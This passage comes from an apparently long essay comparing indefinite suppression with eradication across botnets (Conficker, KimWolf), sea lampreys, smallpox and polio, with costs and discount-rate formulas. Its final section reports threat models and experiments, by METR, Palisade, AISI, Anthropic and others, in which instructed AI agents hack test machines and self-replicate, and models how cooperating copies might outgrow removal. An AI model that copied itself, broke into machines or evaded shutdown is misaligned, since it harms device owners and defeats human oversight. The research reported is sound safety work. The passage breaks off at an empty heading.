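where H is the number at the peak, t is the number of weeks since then and γ is the weekly rate of decline. The median γ was 0.009, which means a fall of 37 percent a year. At that rate it takes about a year and a half for the number to halve and almost ten years for it to fall by 99 percent. The slower countries managed about 23 percent a year and the fastest more than 50. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years, although a software fix had been available before the worm appeared.

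Countries with national centres did no better than the others. If the centres had no effect, a difference in rates of decline at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance more than half the time (p = 0.54). Only about seven of the 62 countries had centres or similar schemes, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. Botfrei's staff also told the researchers that much of Germany's work on Conficker came before the centre opened. But a large effect should have been visible. In many countries, infections declined more slowly than the use of the old Windows versions the worm infected, so much of the apparent clean-up may just have been people buying new computers.

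Internet providers may have ignored Conficker because its creators could no longer use it. This would have been a mistake, since an infected machine is often open to other attacks. About 15 percent of the addresses in GameOver Zeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet, also appeared in the Conficker records. A day-by-day comparison put the overlap at 6 percent.

The size of the outbreak varied much more between countries than the speed of its decline did. After adjusting for how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows, the researchers found that a country's level of computer development and its rate of software piracy together explained 78 percent of the variation in peak infections. People with pirated copies often turn off automatic updates because they fear losing access. Getting updates onto those machines could reduce infections more than a call centre would, though a correlation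 between countries can't prove it.

An evaluation of AbuseHUB, a Dutch clearing house for infection reports, was slightly more encouraging. AbuseHUB was founded by nine internet providers and two other network organisations, which together served over 90 percent of the Dutch broadband market. The Ministry of Economic Affairs helped to fund it and commissioned the evaluation. Van Eeten and colleagues compared infections in 60 countries, using data from several botnets and spam traps. Dutch providers ranked between 50th and 60th, with 60th the cleanest, and only Finland's did consistently better.

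But the Netherlands had ranked about as high before AbuseHUB started, so it had little room to improve. Clean-up sped up slightly relative to other countries, but the change began before the launch, so the researchers called the evidence inconclusive. The share of Dutch infections on networks outside AbuseHUB rose from about 20 percent in 2010 to 39 percent in 2015. Members therefore improved faster than non-members, though the providers that joined may have been the ones already working hardest on the problem.

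AbuseHUB gave its members better data, but they didn't always act on it. Some had waited for two independent sources to report a customer before warning that customer. An infected machine typically has less than a 1 percent chance of appearing in two sources, so this rule discarded more than 90 percent of the reports. Van Eeten and colleagues concluded that the Dutch effort was probably at least ten times too small.

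Finland has had low infection rates for years and offers the best evidence that persistent cleanup works. Its internet providers, telecoms regulator and national response team have run a joint notification system since 2005, and the providers act on most of the infections they detect. Finland's wealth and modern computers probably explain part of its low infection rate, but the Netherlands has the same advantages and a higher rate.

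The Conficker results also show how cheap suppression could become if nobody created new botnets. If the cost of dealing with a botnet falls by 37 percent a year along with the number of infected machines, its present value at a 3 percent discount rate is only 2.5 times the first year's cost, compared with 33 times for a cost that stays flat forever. In practice the total cost doesn't fall this way, because criminals keep infecting more machines.

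### Small criminal incomes and large defence bills

Anderson and colleagues separated what criminals earn from what crime costs everyone else. They divided the cost to society into three parts:

- *Direct losses* are what victims lose, such as money taken from a bank account and the time spent recovering it.
- *Indirect losses* fall on society more widely, for example when people avoid online banking out of fear. The study also counts cleaning infected computers here, though in the terms used for lampreys and malaria it is management spending.
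- *Defence costs* pay for prevention, including antivirus software, spam filters and police.

Criminals' income is usually much smaller than these costs. The botnet that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion on stopping spam. Another estimate in the study put botnet operators' income at no more than 50 cents per infected machine per year. Paying a technician $70 to clean one machine therefore costs at least 140 times what the operator would earn from it in a year.

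The study gives these worldwide estimates for the years around 2010 to 2012:

| Cost | Dollars per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Owners' clean-up of infected machines | 10 billion | A cautious guess for Britain, multiplied by 20 |
| Companies' general defences | 10 billion | A guess at the order of magnitude |
| Antivirus software | 3.4 billion | An assumed 10 dollars per British household that uses it, scaled up |
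| Fixing flaws in software | 1 billion | An assumption for illustration |
| Police and other law enforcement | 400 million | American spending, doubled |
| Clean-up by internet providers | 40 million | Scaled up from Britain, using Germany's experience |

Anderson and colleagues refused to add up their figures because they feared that people would quote the total without its caveats. They were right to worry, because two guesses of 10 billion dollars each would make up four fifths of the table's total. The estimate for owners' clean-up is based on a figure of 500 million dollars for Britain, which had about 1.1 million infected households. That is roughly 450 dollars per household, more than six times Clayton's price for a technician. The worldwide estimate is less extreme, at 100 dollars for each of the 100 million infections a year that Anderson and colleagues assume elsewhere. But automatic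 updates remove many of those infections at no cost to the owner.

The general pattern is more reliable than the amounts. *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019), by much the same team, again found that new kinds of computer crime cost each citizen tens of cents a year, while defending against the infrastructure behind online crime cost tens of dollars. In slides for a conference talk, Clayton (2020) put the cost of defence higher, at around 100 dollars per person.

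Both studies conclude that societies should spend less on defences such as antivirus software and more on catching criminals. The gap between losses and defence costs doesn't prove this, since the defences may be keeping the losses low. A better argument is that a small number of gangs commit much of the crime, so a few arrests could prevent a lot of it. But the criminals often live in countries that won't cooperate, and filters would still be needed against the gangs that remained.

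Criminals can also rebuild cheaply. Around 2011, specialists charged about 130 dollars to infect 1,000 computers in the United States and as little as 3 dollars per 1,000 in China. At the study's assumed average of 50 dollars per 1,000, a million new infections would cost 50,000 dollars, while sending technicians to clean a million computers would cost 70 million dollars. At those prices, defenders can't keep up by cleaning computers unless they also fix the weaknesses that let the criminals in.

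### Televisions, cameras and other cheap devices

The largest recent botnets consist mainly of household devices, which are harder to clean than computers. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) describes a March 2026 operation against four of them: Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid and Mossad. Together they had infected more than three million devices, mostly ones such as video recorders, web cameras and home routers. Their operators sold access to other criminals, who used the devices to flood targets with traffic.

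According to court documents, the four botnets issued more than 316,000 attack commands. Some victims reported tens of thousands of dollars in losses and repairs. Multiplying these numbers would not give a meaningful total, because many commands may have hit the same target and most attacks may have done little damage.

Krebs on Security (2026) reports that KimWolf's operators used Aisuru to launch it in October 2025 and that it could reach devices behind a home network's protection. By mid-January it had taken over more than two million Android television boxes, according to ThaiCERT's *Kimwolf Botnet Emerges as a Major Threat* (2026). These were uncertified models, which are cheaper because they lack Google's approval and the security updates that come with it. The buyers save money, but much of the cost falls on people whose websites the boxes are used to attack.

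Another botnet of such devices, BadBox 2.0, may be bigger still. Barracuda's *Top threat trends of the 2025 botnet landscape* (2026) puts it at more than 10 million devices. Barracuda sells security products, and even official counts can be badly wrong. When Dutch police took down the Bredolab botnet, the announced figure was 30 million machines, but Anderson and colleagues say the evidence pointed to about three million. The same machines had probably been counted many times as their internet addresses changed.

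Defenders had already tried to shut down KimWolf's control servers in December 2025. Its developers responded by adding a new function to the software, which Unit 42, a security company's research team, found in February 2026. Krebs on Security reports that publishing the weakness KimWolf exploited slowed its spread only somewhat. The March operation went further, seizing domains and servers in the United States while police in Canada and Germany targeted the people who ran the botnets. The Justice Department thanked about 20 companies and non-profits, including Shadowserver, for their help, so much of the investigation's cost probably never appeared in a police budget.

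Police have to keep repeating such operations. In November 2026 they announced the fourth "season" of Operation Endgame, an international campaign against the services that cybercriminals depend on. They seized 235 servers and 257 domains and recovered 6.4 million stolen credentials, according to Shadowserver's *News & Insights*. Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks malicious internet addresses, found 21,425 botnet control servers in the second half of 2025, up 56 percent from 13,720 in the second half of 2024. Better detection could explain part of the increase, but the counts provide no evidence that takedowns are shrinking the problem overall.

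Seizing a control server leaves the devices infected or at least vulnerable, so another criminal may be able to take them over. A television box without security updates may have to be replaced. At an assumed 40 dollars each, replacing three million devices would cost 120 million dollars, or 25 times what Shadowserver spends in a year. The owners have little reason to pay while their televisions still work.

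## When is paying every year cheaper than eradication?

Paying every year is cheaper when eradication costs too much given its chance of success, or when most of the spending would have to continue afterwards. Neither condition applied to smallpox, because eradicating it cost roughly 300 million dollars and saved the world more than a billion a year. The case for eradicating polio is less clear, because donors have put more than 21 billion dollars into the effort since 1988 and the disease still paralyses children.

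### Comparing the two bills

An eradication campaign can fail, and a successful one still needs people to watch for the population's return. Allowing for both, eradication is cheaper if

E/p + V < (S + D)/r

Each eradication attempt costs E and succeeds with probability p, so trying until one works costs E/p on average. Surveillance afterwards costs V in present value. Suppression costs S a year and the remaining damage costs D a year, so the present value of bearing both forever is (S + D)/r at a discount rate of r.

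The imaginary agency in the first section spends 25 million dollars a year on a pest that still causes 75 million in damage. Suppose an eradication attempt costs 400 million and has a one in four chance of working, and that surveillance would then cost 5 million a year.

| Discount rate | Suppression and damage | Eradication and surveillance | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 3,333 million | 1,767 million | Eradication |
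| 7 percent | 1,429 million | 1,671 million | Suppression |

Suppression becomes cheaper than eradication at a discount rate of just under 6 percent. Higher rates favour suppression because the agency pays for eradication now and gets most of the benefit decades later. The formula also assumes that eradication attempts are quick. If the benefits started ten years late, they would lose about a quarter of their value at a 3 percent rate and about half at 7 percent.

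E/p assumes that every attempt costs the same and has the same chance of success, however many have already failed. In reality a failure is evidence that the method doesn't work. The rule can allow for this if the agency applies it to one attempt at a time, by rearranging it as

E < p × [(S + D)/r − V]

Suppose the agency thinks there is an even chance that its method can never work. If the method can work, each attempt succeeds half the time. The first attempt therefore has a 25 percent chance of success, which falls to 17 percent after one failure and 10 percent after two. At a 3 percent discount rate, the first three attempts are worth 792 million, 528 million and 317 million dollars. Each costs 400 million, so the agency should give up after two failures.

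The chance of successful eradication varies widely with the setting. Jones and Adams, in *Eradication of Sea Lampreys from the Laurentian Great Lakes is Possible*, cite 581 successes in 650 attempts to eradicate rats, mostly from small islands. At that success rate, repeating attempts until one succeeds would cost on average only 12 percent more than a single attempt. They add that eradication has been much harder almost everywhere else.

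### Why the bill stays high when few are left

The cost of suppression also depends on how low an agency tries to hold the population. If a population of N individuals grows at a rate g, somebody has to remove gN of them a year to keep it steady. Each removal has a handling cost, a, and a search cost that rises as the individuals become rarer. If finding one takes twice as long when there are half as many, the search cost is b/N, and the yearly bill is

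gN × (a + b/N) = g(aN + b)

As the population shrinks, gaN falls but gb stays the same, because the agency removes fewer individuals and each takes proportionately longer to find. The table uses invented values of 0.5 a year for g, $10 for a and $1 million for b.

| Population | Removals per year | Cost of each removal | Yearly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | $11 | $5.5 million |
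| 100,000 | 50,000 | $20 | $1 million |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | $110 | $550,000 |
| 1,000 | 500 | $1,010 | $505,000 |
| 2 | 1 | $500,010 | $500,010 |

Cutting the population from 10,000 to two saves only 9 percent of the bill. Removing the last two saves all of it.

If the agency could remove all 10,000 faster than they breed, the search would cost 1 million × (1/10,000 + 1/9,999 + … + 1/2 + 1), or about 9.8 million dollars, and handling would add 100,000 dollars. The last ten individuals would account for nearly 30 percent of the search cost. Holding the population at 10,000 forever has a present value of 18.3 million dollars at a 3 percent discount rate and 7.9 million at 7 percent, so eradication is cheaper at 3 percent and suppression is cheaper at 7. But if fewer than about 700 were left, eradication would be cheaper even at 7 percent. Counting the damage that a suppressed population still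 does would strengthen the case for eradication.

Economists have found the same pattern for diseases. *Optimal Disease Eradication* (Barrett and Hoel, 2007) shows that when eradication is feasible, the best policy is either a low vaccination rate or eradication, never a permanently high rate. A country that vaccinates almost enough people to eliminate a disease has to vaccinate each new generation at nearly the full cost of elimination, when slightly more effort for a few years would end that cost.

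### The last lampreys

In 2019 Marc Gaden, the Great Lakes Fishery Commission's spokesman, told WKAR that there was "no possibility of getting that last mating pair" of sea lampreys, and that even if it were possible, it would cost far more than the fishery is worth (*Sea Lamprey Populations At Near Historic Lows In Lakes Michigan And Ontario*). His claim implies that b in the formula is enormous, which is easy to believe because Lake Superior alone has more than 1,500 tributaries.

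But nobody has to hunt down the last pair if control kills enough of each generation for the population to die out by itself. Jones and Adams calculated how much is enough. If each spawning lamprey leaves α offspring that survive to adulthood when lampreys are scarce, the population shrinks as long as control removes more than

1 − 1/α

of each generation before it spawns. With an α of 10, for example, control has to remove more than nine in ten.

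Counts of adult lampreys from 1994 to 2019 gave an estimate of 2.43 for α. That estimate already reflects the effect of the poison now in use, so new methods would have to remove another 59 percent of the lampreys that survive it. A simulation of Lake Michigan with no control gave 9.92, which means removing 90 percent in total. Both percentages are for a 50 percent chance of success. For a 97.5 percent chance, the additional removal rises from 59 to 76 percent.

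Fondriest's *Is eradicating Great Lakes sea lamprey an "impossible dream?"* notes that Lake Michigan's lampreys persist despite having fallen by 92 percent, from 1.3 million before control to about 100,000. Jones suggests that control fails to meet other conditions for eradication. Part of the explanation may be simpler. A 92 percent smaller population doesn't mean that control kills 92 percent of each generation, because survivors do better when they are less crowded. In the simulation's model, a population that has settled 92 percent below its natural level is losing only about 88 percent of each generation, just short of the 90 percent required for eradication.

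The remaining two percentage points could be very hard to achieve. Some lampreys live where current methods can't reach them, and Jones and Adams think eradication would need a new method, such as genetic control. Jones told Great Lakes Now (2020) that the proposal was "mostly just a provocation." A year after his remark about the last pair, Gaden told the same outlet that people at the Commission were talking about eradication.

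Eradicating lampreys would end a recurring cost of about 140 million dollars a year, by the earlier estimate. At a 3 percent discount rate, that saving has a present value of 4.7 billion dollars. An attempt with a one-in-five chance of success would therefore be worth up to about 930 million, less a fifth of the cost of later surveillance. Most of that value comes from a rough estimate of the fish that lampreys kill. If the governments counted only their own spending of 29 million a year, an attempt would be worth at most about 190 million.

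*Trade-offs between suppression and eradication of sea lampreys from the Great Lakes* (2021) concludes that the greatest challenge may be creating suitable social, political, legal and institutional conditions. Money may therefore not be the main obstacle. The paper also suggests preparing now in case public opposition to pesticides and barriers forces a change of method.

### Why people and countries stop short

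The lamprey threshold has the same form as the one for vaccination. If each infected person would infect R₀ others in a population with no immunity, a disease dies out once more than a fraction 1 − 1/R₀ of the population is immune. Barrett's *Global Disease Eradication* gives an R₀ of about 6 for polio, so the threshold is 83 percent. For measles, R₀ can be more than twice as high, which puts the threshold above 91 percent.

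People who decide for themselves whether to get vaccinated are unlikely to eradicate a disease. Geoffard and Philipson (1995), in *Disease Eradication*, analysed private demand for vaccines, which falls as a disease becomes rarer. Suppose vaccination costs a person 10 dollars in fees, time and side effects, and an infection costs 1,000 dollars. Vaccination is worthwhile only while the risk of infection is above 1 percent. As more people get vaccinated, the risk falls towards 1 percent, and the rest no longer choose vaccination even though the disease is still circulating. Cutting the cost to 1 dollar lets the risk fall to 0.1 percent before demand stops, but not to zero. Even a free vaccine takes time and can have side effects, so governments usually have to do more than give it away.

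Eradicating a disease is a global public good, meaning that every country benefits whether or not it helped to pay. But eradication requires every country to eliminate the disease, so a single one can block it. As the others succeed, fewer infections cross the last country's borders, which gives it even less reason to act.

Suppose eliminating a disease from the last country that has it would cost that country 500 million dollars and save it 10 million a year, worth 333 million at a 3 percent discount rate. The country would lose 167 million, so it has a financial reason to refuse. Suppose success would also save other countries 100 million a year, worth 3.3 billion. WHO can't force the country to take part, but the other countries could cover its 167 million loss and still gain more than 3 billion.

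In *Eradication versus control*, Barrett argues that this makes eradication in some ways easier to finance than suppression. A rich country that has already eliminated measles gains little by paying for measles control abroad, so its spending would be aid. If it pays for eradication instead, it can eventually stop vaccinating its own children.

### Smallpox

Smallpox still killed 1.5 to 2 million people in 1967. Barrett estimates that eradicating it saves about 1.35 billion dollars a year by avoiding both infections and vaccinations. International donors paid about 100 million dollars over ten years toward eradication. At a 3 percent discount rate, the present value of the benefit is 45 billion dollars, which gives Barrett's ratio of 450 dollars in benefits for every dollar donors paid.

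That ratio leaves out what the affected countries spent. Donors paid only about a third of the cost of eliminating smallpox from developing countries, so the whole cost was closer to 300 million dollars and the ratio closer to 150 to 1. Barrett's *Global Disease Eradication* gives an even lower ratio, 90 to 1, which is what a cost of 300 million dollars and a 5 percent discount rate would produce. The decision would be the same at any of these ratios. Even at 300 million dollars per attempt, eradication would have been worth trying with a 1 percent chance of success.

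The campaign still nearly failed for lack of money. The United States alone saved about 150 million dollars a year in vaccination costs, a saving worth 5 billion dollars, and would have come out ahead even if it had paid the whole international bill. Yet for the first seven years, donors gave a total of less than 200,000 dollars a year in cash. Barrett suggests that each country hoped others would pay, and that the benefits within each country were spread too thinly for anyone to lobby hard for them.

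Donors also had some reason to be sceptical, because campaigns to eradicate hookworm, yellow fever, yaws and malaria had all failed. The smallpox campaign is the famous example because it succeeded, so its benefit-cost ratio is a poor guide to what the next campaign will return.

### Polio

By 2007 the campaign against polio had cost more than 4 billion dollars and reduced cases by 99 percent, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Eradicating polio better option than control* (2007). But the virus persisted in parts of India, Nigeria, Pakistan and Afghanistan. Critics questioned whether it was worth asking donors for more money, and proposed holding polio at a low level instead.

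Kimberly Thompson and Radboud Duintjer Tebbens answered them in *Eradication versus control for poliomyelitis* (2007). They modelled polio using data from India and estimated the cost of two kinds of control over 20 years, with future costs discounted.

| Policy | Cost over 20 years | Paralysed each year |
|---|---|---|
| Routine vaccination only | More than 3.5 billion dollars | About 200,000 |
| Intensive control | About 10 billion dollars | About 1,500 |

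Intensive control would prevent nearly 4 million cases of paralysis for an extra 6.5 billion dollars, or about 1,600 dollars per case. Thompson and Duintjer Tebbens concluded that eradication would prevent more cases and cost less than control, even if completing it required several billion dollars more, "as long as it is technically achievable."

Nineteen years later, nobody has shown that paying every year to control polio is cheaper than eradicating it. In *Donors & Financing*, the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), the partnership that runs the campaign, reports over 21 billion dollars in donations since 1988. About 17 billion of that came after the 2007 count, or more than 900 million a year. Total spending is higher, because GPEI's *Financial Needs to End Polio* excludes national governments' own spending and the injected vaccine that Gavi, another partnership, pays for.

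The critics were right about how hard the last stage would be, but their alternative, intensive control, would not have been cheap. At a 3 percent discount rate, 10 billion dollars over 20 years is about 670 million a year in 2007 prices, or just over a billion in today's prices. The world has paid roughly what intensive control would have cost, and by 2024 it had fewer cases than that policy was expected to allow. It could have saved a lot of money only by accepting far more paralysed children. The cost comparison is rough because the two figures may not cover the same vaccines and staff.

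Polio also shows why the cost stays high as cases fall. GPEI reports that the campaign vaccinated 440 million children in 2025. Wild polio paralysed 41 people that year, down from 99 in 2024, according to EMPHNET's *Vaccines are bringing us closer to the eradication of polio*. Vaccinators can't tell which children the virus would have reached, so the cost depends on how many children there are.

The oral vaccine, the campaign's main tool, contains a weakened live virus that can regain its strength as it spreads among people with little immunity. The most common of the resulting variants, type 2, caused 448 cases in 2024 and 136 in 2025 up to September. In a 2004 paper, Barrett expected wild polio to be gone by about 2005. The current targets are the end of 2027 for wild polio and the end of 2029 for the type 2 variant.

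Money is getting scarcer too. The minutes of GPEI's *Meeting of the Polio Oversight Board (POB)* (2025) record a budget of 786 million dollars for 2026, down 323 million, or 29 percent, from 2025. The board tried to protect vaccination campaigns in Afghanistan and Pakistan, the last two countries with endemic wild polio, but cut outbreak response from 438 million to 300 million. According to a GPEI action plan (2025), the cut to surveillance outside those two countries is 34 percent and could delay the discovery of outbreaks. New pledges in December 2025 reduced the funding gap for the strategy through 2029 from 1.7 billion dollars to 440 million. Britain, which had given more than 1.75 billion, later announced that it planned to stop.

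As Barrett points out, what donors have already spent doesn't matter to whether the eradication campaign is worth continuing. If the annual budget stayed at its 2026 level through 2029, finishing would cost about $3.1 billion. Barrett cites an expected saving of $1.5 billion a year once the world stops vaccinating, which is worth $50 billion at a 3 percent discount rate. On those figures, a 6 percent chance of success would be enough to justify continuing.

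But the world no longer plans to stop vaccinating. The strategy for the years after eradication withdraws the oral vaccine but keeps routine immunisation, surveillance, outbreak response and the secure storage of virus samples (fundsforNGOs, 2026), so the saving could be much smaller. If we assume it is 300 million dollars a year, the campaign would need a 31 percent chance of success at a 3 percent discount rate and 73 percent at 7 percent. These thresholds would be lower if the calculation included the value of preventing paralysis, or what the world would spend on control if it gave up on eradication.

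A 2010 study in the journal *Vaccine*, as summarised by The Communication Initiative, put the eradication campaign's net benefits at 40 to 50 billion dollars or more if wild polio stopped spreading within five years. It did not, so the estimate no longer applies.

The signs are better this year, with Pakistan reporting only three polio cases by late July, according to Ahmed (2026) in *WHO sees 'historic opportunity' to end polio in Pakistan*. Afghanistan is closer to Barrett's last country, but paying it may not be enough. The authorities there ban women from community vaccination work, which keeps vaccinators out of many homes. Parts of Pakistan also remain too dangerous for vaccinators to enter.

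### The cost of waiting

Delaying eradication can be expensive even when a population is stable. In the first example, the agency expected to spend 1.6 billion dollars on eradication. At 3 percent interest, waiting a year saves 48 million but costs the agency and the public an avoidable 95 million (the 100 million recurring cost less 5 million for surveillance). At 7 percent, waiting saves 112 million and is the better choice.

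If the population is still growing, delay can also rule out eradication. A crew that can remove 10,000 animals a year from a population growing at the earlier rate of 0.5 can shrink it only while it is below 20,000, because above that more than 10,000 are added each year. A population of 1,000 reaches that size in about six years. It will probably have spread by then, and searching ten times the area takes roughly ten times as long, so b rises with N.

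Ahmed, Hudgins and colleagues (2021) call this kind of loss the cost of inaction in *Managing biological invasions*. Cuthbert and colleagues estimate that managing invasive species late rather than immediately has added about 1.2 trillion dollars to costs worldwide. That is almost as much as all the damage and management spending they found on record for 1960 to 2020. Either prompt action would have prevented nearly all of those recorded costs, which is hard to believe, or the model includes costs that nobody recorded. The estimate is therefore stronger evidence that delay raises costs than it is for the 1.2 trillion dollar figure.

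The same is true of diseases. Barrett notes that a campaign against a new disease has to vaccinate fewer people than one against an established disease, so eradication can be worthwhile at first but a poor investment later.

Nobody knows at first which arrivals will become serious pests, so an agency that tried to eradicate all of them would waste money on species that would have died out or done little harm. Waiting for a better method can also make sense when the population has stopped spreading. Lampreys have occupied the Great Lakes for about a century, so postponing eradication until genetic control is ready would mean paying the usual control costs for another few years but would probably not make eradication much harder.

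### Conditions that favour each choice

| Question | Eradication | Suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Can control reach every individual? | Yes: smallpox had no animal host to hide in | No: some lampreys live where poison can't reach them |
| Can the population return? | Not easily: Britain's muskrats had no land border to cross | Yes: muskrats keep entering the Netherlands from Germany |
| How much spending stops afterwards? | Most of it, as with smallpox vaccination | Little of it, as current plans for polio suggest |
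| Can one party block success? | No, or others can pay it to cooperate | Yes, and money doesn't change its mind |
| How far has it spread? | It is still small and local | It is widespread and the damage is tolerable |
| What is the discount rate? | Low | High |

The choice also depends on whether funders will support a campaign until it is finished. In Thompson and Duintjer Tebbens's polio model, wavering commitment led to failure, a higher total cost and many more cases. Even small reductions in vaccination could set off large outbreaks. This makes funding decisions difficult for donors, because each remaining case looks more expensive to prevent just when cutting back is most dangerous. A government that expects to lose patience should probably start with a level of suppression it can afford.

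## Could rogue AI become a population that has to be suppressed indefinitely?

It could, but so far researchers have seen AI systems spread by themselves only in tests, on machines chosen to be easy targets. For rogue AI to become established, as lampreys and muskrats have, three things would have to be true:

- Copies can sustain themselves. Each needs a machine powerful enough to run it, and enough of them must be able to make further copies without human help.
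- Additions keep pace with removals. New copies have to appear at least as fast as owners, internet providers and police get rid of old ones.
- No single shutdown reaches every copy. If they all ran in one company's data centre, the company could switch them off and nobody would have to pay for suppression.

Ordinary botnets can meet the last two conditions, but they depend on criminals to run them and find new victims, which a self-spreading AI could do itself.

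### From threat model to experiment

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, described this threat in 2024 as "rogue replication". In its scenario, somebody steals or leaks a capable model. Copies then make money, for instance through online fraud, and use it to rent computers in many places so that the authorities can't find them all. METR saw no decisive barrier to this, but at the time its view rested on argument and had not been demonstrated.

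In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute tested seven leading models on the separate skills an AI needs to copy itself. The models did well at obtaining computing power but struggled to install copies and keep access to the machines, and they did not yet have every skill required.

Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested the steps together in May 2026. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told AI agents to break into another computer and set up a working AI there. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 29 of 36 runs (81 percent), not counting four in which it refused. Claude Opus 4, released nine months before it, succeeded in 6 percent.

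In these runs, Claude installed Qwen, a Chinese model that anyone can download, rather than a copy of itself. Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights, the numbers that make up the model. When Qwen models had to install copies of themselves, the best of them succeeded in 33 percent of runs. That figure is more relevant to a self-sustaining population, because each new copy would have to make the next copies.

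The same Qwen model spread through a chain of three more machines in three countries in 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human help. In a larger set of runs, another Qwen model succeeded 19 percent of the time on the first machine, 9 percent on the second and 6 percent on the third. With only one attempt at each stage, about one run in a thousand would get through all three. But a real population could make repeated attempts, so a low success rate might only slow its spread.

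The targets were much easier to attack than most real ones. Each had a single simple flaw that the researchers had planted and no other defences, and the agent knew which machine to attack. The machines also needed specialised AI chips, which few computers on the internet have. Air and colleagues think finding suitable machines would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory. Making a copy took 30 to 60 minutes. If every copy made another each hour, there would be more than a billion in 30 hours, so a shortage of suitable machines would limit the population long before copying speed did.

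In June, university researchers Guan, Blanchard and colleagues published *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, which describes a longer test of an AI worm, a program that uses AI to spread from one computer to the next. Over 15 week-long runs on an isolated network of 33 machines, the worm copied itself to an average of 20 machines, or 62 percent of the network. Only about a third of its 954 attempts produced a new copy, but different copies kept returning to machines that earlier attempts had failed to infect. According to Guan and colleagues, surviving copies can also reinfect machines after someone cleans them, much as muskrats return when trapping stops.

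This network was easy to attack too, because the researchers had planted at least one known kind of weakness in every machine. They also gave the worm purpose-built tools for copying itself. In the main runs, the copies shared a pool of AI chips instead of each setting up its own model. In a separate test, setting up a model succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts. The results show how quickly the worm could add machines but not whether it could keep up with people trying to remove it.

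Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, tested whether cheap household devices could replace the expensive chips. Their team at Anthropic ran a small Google model across 15 Android television boxes that cost about $55 each. The model produced less than half a token (a word or part of a word) per second, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*.

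The team separately tested whether models could spread across eight simulated devices. GLM-5.2, a larger Chinese model that anyone can download, reached all eight in four of five trials (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). Small models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match GLM-5.2 in these simplified tests by the end of 2026.

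They expect such a population to have a doubling time of days and no central point where anyone could shut it off. It would also have little computing power. Stanciuc reports that a network as large as KimWolf, the botnet of more than two million television boxes, would have about as much as 40 Nvidia H100 chips. Renting that many would cost roughly $0.9 to $1.4 million a year at the cloud prices that Air and colleagues quote. The population could do only a modest amount of reasoning, but it could still flood websites with traffic, as KimWolf did.

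In all three experiments, people told the AI to spread, so the results don't show that a model would do so unprompted. Air and colleagues note that the AI Security Institute has seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations. But a population could still spread if somebody instructed the first copy to do so. In the Palisade chain, each copy passed the original instruction on to the next.

### When do additions outpace removals?

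If a population of rogue AI doubled every three days, which would fit Zhou and Freeman's estimate, its growth rate would be about 23 percent a day (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 3). Defenders would have to remove copies at the same rate to stop it growing. Infections with the Conficker worm fell at a median rate of about 0.13 percent a day, so clean-up would have to be about 180 times faster than it was for Conficker.

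The population couldn't keep doubling for long, because it would run out of vulnerable devices. If growth slows in proportion to the share of devices already infected, the population settles where that share is

1 − m/g

Here m is the removal rate and g is the growth rate when almost no devices are infected. With g at 23 percent a day, removing 1 percent a day would leave 96 percent of the vulnerable devices infected, and removing 10 percent a day would leave 57 percent. Removing more than 23 percent a day would make the population die out, but any lower rate would leave an established population that somebody has to keep suppressing.

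This calculation assumes that each copy spreads independently. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) examines what happens if copies cooperate. It counts active AI systems, not machines, and compares how many join the population in each period with how many drop out because defenders find them or their computing power runs out.

Without cooperation, a population of N copies changes in each period by

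N × (κq − μ)

where q is the chance that one copy's attempt to add more succeeds, κ is the number of copies added by each success, and μ is the fraction of existing copies lost. If a success adds one copy and a fifth of the copies disappear in each period, the population grows only if more than 20 percent of attempts succeed. Its size makes no difference, so ten copies and ten thousand would grow or shrink at the same percentage rate.

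Cooperating copies can divide up the work and share what they find, so the chance of success rises with their number. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, the whole population makes one joint attempt per period, and a success adds κ copies for every existing one. The chance of success is

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (N/N₀)^−β

where p₀ is the chance for a group of known size N₀, and β measures how much cooperation helps. The population grows when p(N) is above μ/κ. In their example, a group of 16 succeeds 10 percent of the time but needs 20 percent to replace its losses, and β is 0.035. The group therefore dies out. The chance reaches 20 percent at about 463 copies, and any larger population grows, even though no individual copy has become more capable. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after a biologist who found that goldfish survived longer in groups.

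The threshold is very sensitive to the assumptions. These figures come from putting other values into the same model:

| Change to the example | Threshold size |
|---|---|
| None | 463 |
| Cooperation helps twice as much (β = 0.07) | 86 |
| Cooperation helps half as much (β = 0.0175) | about 13,400 |
| A group of 16 succeeds 15 percent of the time | 90 |
| Defenders remove a quarter more copies each period | about 2,900 |

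If a threshold exists, early removal is especially valuable. Once defenders had pushed the population below it, the rest would die out as long as they kept up the usual rate of removal. They would not have to search for the last few individuals, which is what makes many pests expensive to eradicate. In the original example, getting below the threshold would mean removing about a quarter of a population of 600, but 99.5 percent of a population of 100,000.

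The threshold can also fall. A population that is dying out could start to grow if its copies switched to a better model. If one copy working alone can replace its losses, there is no threshold, and defenders have to find every copy.

Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy theory and don't say that any current population is near a threshold. They chose the shape of the success curve partly because larger groups of agents do better at other tasks, such as reproducing software. But nobody has measured β for spreading to new machines, and OpenAI's published results on cybersecurity tasks cover groups of at most 16 agents. Anthropic's tests hint that copies can help one another. Nolan reports that when small models left notes for later copies, success at setting up a model rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent in later ones.

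The model also assumes that copies never run out of machines and that a large population is no easier to detect than a small one. Both assumptions favour large populations, so the idea of a minimum size is more believable than the prediction of unlimited growth above it.

### How realistic is the threat?

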